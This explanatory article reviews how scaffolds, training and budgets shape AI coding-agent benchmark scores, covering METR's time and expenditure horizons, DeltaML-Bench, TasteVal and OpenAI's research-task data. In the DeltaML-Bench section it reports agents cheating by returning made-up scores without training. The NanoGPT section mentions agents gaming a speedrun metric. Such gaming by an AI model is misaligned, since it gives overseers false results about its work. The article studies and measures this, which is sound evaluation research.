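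Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques. The team scored a technique's rarity in each competition as the share of all runs that did not use it. In a competition on eye disease, two Malena runs with different backbones labelled the test images with their own predictions and trained on those labels. No run by AiScientist, MLEvolve or Oneshot did this.

The labels show that a coding agent can search without an imposed policy, but not that its way of searching is better, because nobody compared runs in which the agent used rare techniques or shifted its attention late with otherwise similar runs in which it didn't.

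### Training the backbone instead

Brilliantov and colleagues suspect that recent training has taught models much of what scaffolds used to supply, such as recovering from errors and deciding what to try next. They point to DeepSeek V4, whose preview versions did hardly any better as coding agents than in chat. The final versions, which had more training as coding agents, did clearly better. This fits their explanation, but the final versions may also differ from the previews in other ways.

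A more direct test is to train a model for machine-learning engineering and then change its scaffold. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, with a method called SandMLE. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favors the actions that earned high rewards. This is very slow on ordinary Kaggle tasks because the model has to train other models in every attempt.

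SandMLE therefore generates small artificial tasks. Language-model agents take the structure of a real competition, move it to a new subject and invent a hidden rule that determines the answers. One task is to predict the severity of road damage, which depends on the share of edge pixels in an image plus some noise. Each dataset has only 50 to 200 examples, so a program takes 14 seconds on average instead of 196. Zhou and colleagues made 848 artificial tasks for training from 60 real ones.

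An attempt earns up to 0.1 for using the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission. It earns another 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for passing thresholds that stand for the median, bronze, silver and gold. The method then compares each reward *r* with those of other attempts at the same task:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

If four attempts earn 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, their values of *A* are −1.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +1.5. Training makes the actions in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. A small model might almost never win gold, so without partial rewards it would have little to learn from.

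Zhou and colleagues trained the models in a simple ReAct loop, then tested them on MLE-bench Lite in other scaffolds as well:

| Backbone | Scaffold | Medal rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA-dojo | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 13.6% | 13.6% |
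| Qwen3-30B | AIRA-dojo | 18.2% | 27.3% |

One competition is worth 4.5 points, so the largest gain is three competitions, and some of the other gains could be luck. Still, training helped in five of the six cases. For the 30-billion-parameter model, training in the simple loop helped more than adding either scaffold. But the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher in AIDE without training than in the simple loop with training.

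A second benchmark, MLE-Dojo, shows the same split on 62 other tasks. In the benchmark's own scaffold, the smaller model scored 9.6 against human competitors. Training raised its score to 12.6, while switching to AIDE without training raised it to 37.7. Training raised the larger model's score from 29.1 to 38.6, but switching to AIDE lowered it to 26.0.

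## METR's time and expenditure horizons: measuring and forecasting with a variable budget

AIDE helped one Qwen model and hurt the other, so a score can't be credited to the backbone alone. It also depends on the scaffold and budget, and a rising trend in scores can combine gains from all three. For example, AIRA2's percentile rank was almost 25 points higher with Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight workers than with Gemini 3 Pro and one worker, but 15 of those points came from the extra GPUs.

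Forecasters extend such trends into the future, so they need to know what causes them. METR, the nonprofit that built RE-Bench, publishes the trend that forecasters use most. In July 2026, it proposed a second measure that accounts for the money an agent spends.

### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times shorter.

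METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the agent six runs at each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. With *h* at four hours and *β* at 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These rates are averages over many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

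The best time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

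Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to projections of the time horizon. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite and new test software in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from tenfold to seventeenfold.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts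 the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, as could happen if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for such an error.

Likewise, a scaffold that doubled every model's horizon would bring the trend forward by 3.6 months without making it steeper. The slope overstates the models' own progress only if scaffolds or budgets help later models more than earlier ones. For example, if horizons grew 32-fold in 18 months, which is five doublings, and one of those doublings came from better scaffolds, the models alone would have doubled their horizons every 4.5 months instead of every 3.6.

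### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and the more elaborate Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the backbone propose actions, and other copies rate them.

Many readers suspected that these scaffolds held the models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this with one model from each company. Jurkovic estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times and recalculating the horizons each time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

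The token budget did not seem to explain the result either. Claude Code's initial budget was 8 million tokens per run, and quadrupling it barely changed the horizon. Some failures came from behavior that suits a tool with a human user. Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. Claude Code sometimes finished a bad plan instead of starting again.

This result is reassuring for METR's chart, at least for late-2025 models. If the companies' tools had doubled the horizon, the chart would have been months behind what users could already do. But Jurkovic tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the model trained for it, and acknowledged that small prompt changes might help both tools. None of the four scaffolds keeps a scored population of programs, so the test doesn't measure what AIDE or AIRA2 would add.

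The scaffold also varies across METR's chart, because METR chooses one for each new model using a small set of development tasks. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. This is fairer to each model, but part of a change in the chart can then come from a better match between model and scaffold.

### Scaffolds that changed the score by more

Other comparisons found much larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points.

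That figure leaves out runs hit by a software fault that mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from ReAct's different set of tools, which had a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search. Starace ran all the models with their reasoning modes off, which could make outside planning more valuable than usual.

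Once the faulty runs were excluded, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, while GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by only 6 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. Given these results, a forecaster can't assume scaffold effects will fade as models improve.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) is closer to the machine-learning work that tree-search scaffolds do. Agents try to beat the published results of 48 recent research papers with public code. They work in each paper's original repository, with its bugs and missing documentation, on one H100. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney compared METR's Modular scaffold, which is very similar to ReAct, with their own scaffold, ARG, which explores a tree of solutions, keeps several promising ones, and analyzes failures before trying a repair.

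They used layered checks to look for cheating, such as a program that returns a made-up score without training anything. The checks examined the code, the saved models and the training logs, and a language model then reviewed the record of the run.

| Backbone | Attempts per task | Success, Modular | Success, ARG | Cheating, Modular | Cheating, ARG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 × 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | 10.9% | 0% |
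| GPT-5 | 2 × 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 × 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 × 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | 47.9% | 0% |

The models' ranking depended on the scaffold, with Claude succeeding more often than GPT-5 in Modular but less often in ARG. GPT-5's gain from Modular to ARG can't come from more inference compute, because in the six-hour runs it used slightly fewer tokens in ARG (10.3 million against 11.2 million). Claude's smaller gain is harder to interpret, since it used eight times as many tokens in ARG as in Modular.

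The disappearance of cheating may not be a general property of tree search. Moukpe and colleagues, who built ARG themselves, did not remove its parts one at a time, so the cause could be its prompts, its debugging or the search. They also have no estimate of how much cheating the checks miss, so the table would look the same if ARG's cheating were just harder to detect.

Time limits are also a poor measure of the budget here. Both schedules allow 24 hours per task, but GPT-5 in ARG used an average of 2.4 hours of each six-hour attempt and 3.4 hours of each 12-hour attempt, or about 9.6 hours per task for four attempts and 6.8 for two. The longer attempts succeeded more often, but the four shorter ones solved more of the tasks at least once (62.5% against 56.2%). The shorter attempts are therefore preferable only if the user can try again and check the results.

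### Too little labor

Evaluations understate an agent's ability when they stop it before it has done all the work it usefully could, a problem evaluators call underelicitation. METR's Joel Becker and a co-author argue that this affects many benchmarks. They define enough work as the point where the agent's performance levels off or, for anyone concerned with cost, where it has spent more than a human would on the same task.

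METR gives three examples besides RE-Bench. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. On PaperBench, people replicating research papers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. On WeirdML, the tasks would cost hundreds of dollars in human labor, while an agent spends a few dollars at most.

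None of these examples shows how much more the agents would have scored with a larger budget. The correlation on PostTrainBench may arise because runs that are going well last longer. The models first tested on PaperBench levelled off after a few hours, so more time would probably not have helped them. The argument is stronger for newer models, which can make better use of a long run, but Becker and the co-author mostly predict this rather than measure it. They also expect repeated sampling to bring diminishing returns, with at best a constant gain each time the number of attempts doubles.

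A larger budget can also make progress look faster than it is. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, part of METR's trend comes from increased spending. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has published an estimate that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost. By that estimate, the share has not risen, and total costs are growing because the tasks are getting longer.

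If the 3% estimate is right, it also supports Becker's complaint, because an agent that costs 3% as much as a person could spend about 33 times as much before it reached the human cost. The extra spending might not improve its score, and quadrupling the tokens for Claude Code did not help. Measuring scores at many budgets, rather than one, would show whether it does.

### The expenditure horizon

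In July, METR (2026) proposed summarizing such a curve by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent and human curves in the 2024 RE-Bench results also crossed, but METR measured those budgets in hours. The expenditure horizon is measured in dollars, which puts human labor, inference compute and experiment compute on one scale.

If *A(x)* is the improvement an agent achieves with *x* dollars and a person needs *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget *x*\* at which the two curves cross:

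$$A(x^{*}) = \frac{x^{*}}{c}.$$

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Most of the recent improvements were small, so METR could estimate a fairly steady price per improvement.

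Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model estimated 10 hours for each 1%, but its estimates for the contributors' six records were too low, so METR multiplied the figure by 1.58 and got 16 hours. At $150 an hour, this comes to about $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

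The uncertainty in the correction factor alone means this price could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. The price also leaves out background work. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, while METR's estimate for all contributors over two years is only 1,650 hours.

Six models then worked alone on the record from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and on experiments with 32 GPUs. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, which left both models with horizons of $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of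 human labor would have bought a 4% speedup.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold wasted many of them. A more efficient scaffold would reach the same speedup for less money but would not raise the horizon much. Opus 4.8's improvement stopped at about 1.5%, which is worth $3,750 of human work, so its horizon could not exceed that amount even if the experiments were free. It would have needed better ideas to get further. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

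The horizon depends heavily on the assumed human price:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the price from $2,500 to $1,000 cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the agent's whole budget, so it presumably depends on the curve staying nearly flat beyond that budget. The underlying cost curves are more informative than these horizons because readers can use them with their own estimate of the human price.

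Some of the speedup would also be useless in practice. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks such as stopping as soon as the model first reached the required accuracy. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading.

These results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies have released stronger models since. The horizon will also stop being useful once agents keep pace with people at every budget, because the curves will no longer cross. When that happens, METR suggests reporting the cost of each 1% improvement by agents, as it already does for humans. Neither measure covers people working with agents, which is the usual arrangement in research.

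### Choosing better experiments

When experiments take most of the budget, an agent that chooses them well can save a lot of money. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent implements them so that the model's own programming ability doesn't affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

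The score is a compute multiplier, the experiment compute an expert needed for a given result divided by the compute the model needed. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it reached the experts' results with less than half the compute. Its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

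Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn measured the final scores instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout, so the same runs support two very different forecasts.

One possible reason is that scores rise slowly with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, a model that scores 1.5 points higher at equal compute matches the gain from doubling compute, and one that scores 5 points higher matches the gain from a tenfold increase. Steady progress in scores would then produce exponential growth in the multiplier. The multiplier is the better measure for a lab that is short of GPUs, while the final score shows more directly whether agents are finding better solutions. With eight unpublished tasks, a long-range forecast based on either measure would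 be premature.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

All these benchmarks have a metric that a computer can check, but much research work does not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed real tasks for the company's researchers without help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

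These rates are far below what a 27-hour time horizon would suggest. For a rough comparison, fitting METR's type of curve to the two rates for each month, with three hours and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's highest, and the doubling time is about five months. Two points per curve are too few to show that OpenAI's trend is slower than METR's, but the difference in level is too large for the method to explain.

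The kind of work explains part of the difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the human times come from people who are new to the problem, whereas an employee's two-hour task may rely on months of knowledge about the company's code. Automatic grading is also more lenient than a colleague's review. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed all the tests.

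Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from OpenAI's data that METR-based forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do and that the gap is widening. The evidence for a gap is good, but the claim that it is widening relies mainly on growth at 80% success from June to October, a short period for a trend. The data also don't show that METR's measurements are wrong, since METR warns that a time horizon does not carry over to ordinary jobs.

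OpenAI's figures have the same problem as a leaderboard, because the models, scaffolds and budgets all changed. The median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% from September. The report doesn't show how much of the increase in success rate came from this extra spending.

### Reporting results so that others can forecast from them

An invented example shows why a single trend line is not enough. Two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds with different budgets per task:

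| Backbone | Old scaffold, $10 | Old scaffold, $100 | New scaffold, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| 2026 model | 42% | 58% | 70% |

If developers had reported only the cheapest result for the old model and the best result for the new one, the success rate would appear to jump from 30% to 70%. The new model accounts for 12 of these 40 points with the old scaffold at $10, but 25 with the new scaffold at $100. A forecaster needs the whole table because the new model also benefits more from the new scaffold and larger budget, so no single way of dividing the gain is correct.

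Developers should therefore report performance over a range of budgets, listing inference and experiment compute separately. They should report the budget the agent actually used, since an agent with a 12-hour limit may stop after one hour. If the result is the best of several attempts, they should also report how many attempts there were and how the agent chose among them.

To measure progress in models, evaluators should also run each new model with the same scaffold and the same set of budgets. Such a series will eventually become unfair, as one based on AIDE would be to a modern coding agent. When evaluators change scaffolds, they should run several models in both the old and new ones so readers can see how much of the jump in scores comes from the new scaffold.

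The best result from any scaffold belongs in a separate series. It matters most to someone who needs to know whether a model could do something dangerous, because a determined user won't stick to a standard scaffold. It is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and it depends on how hard the evaluators tried. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. Evaluators should report that effort and the share of runs in which the agent cheated along with the score.
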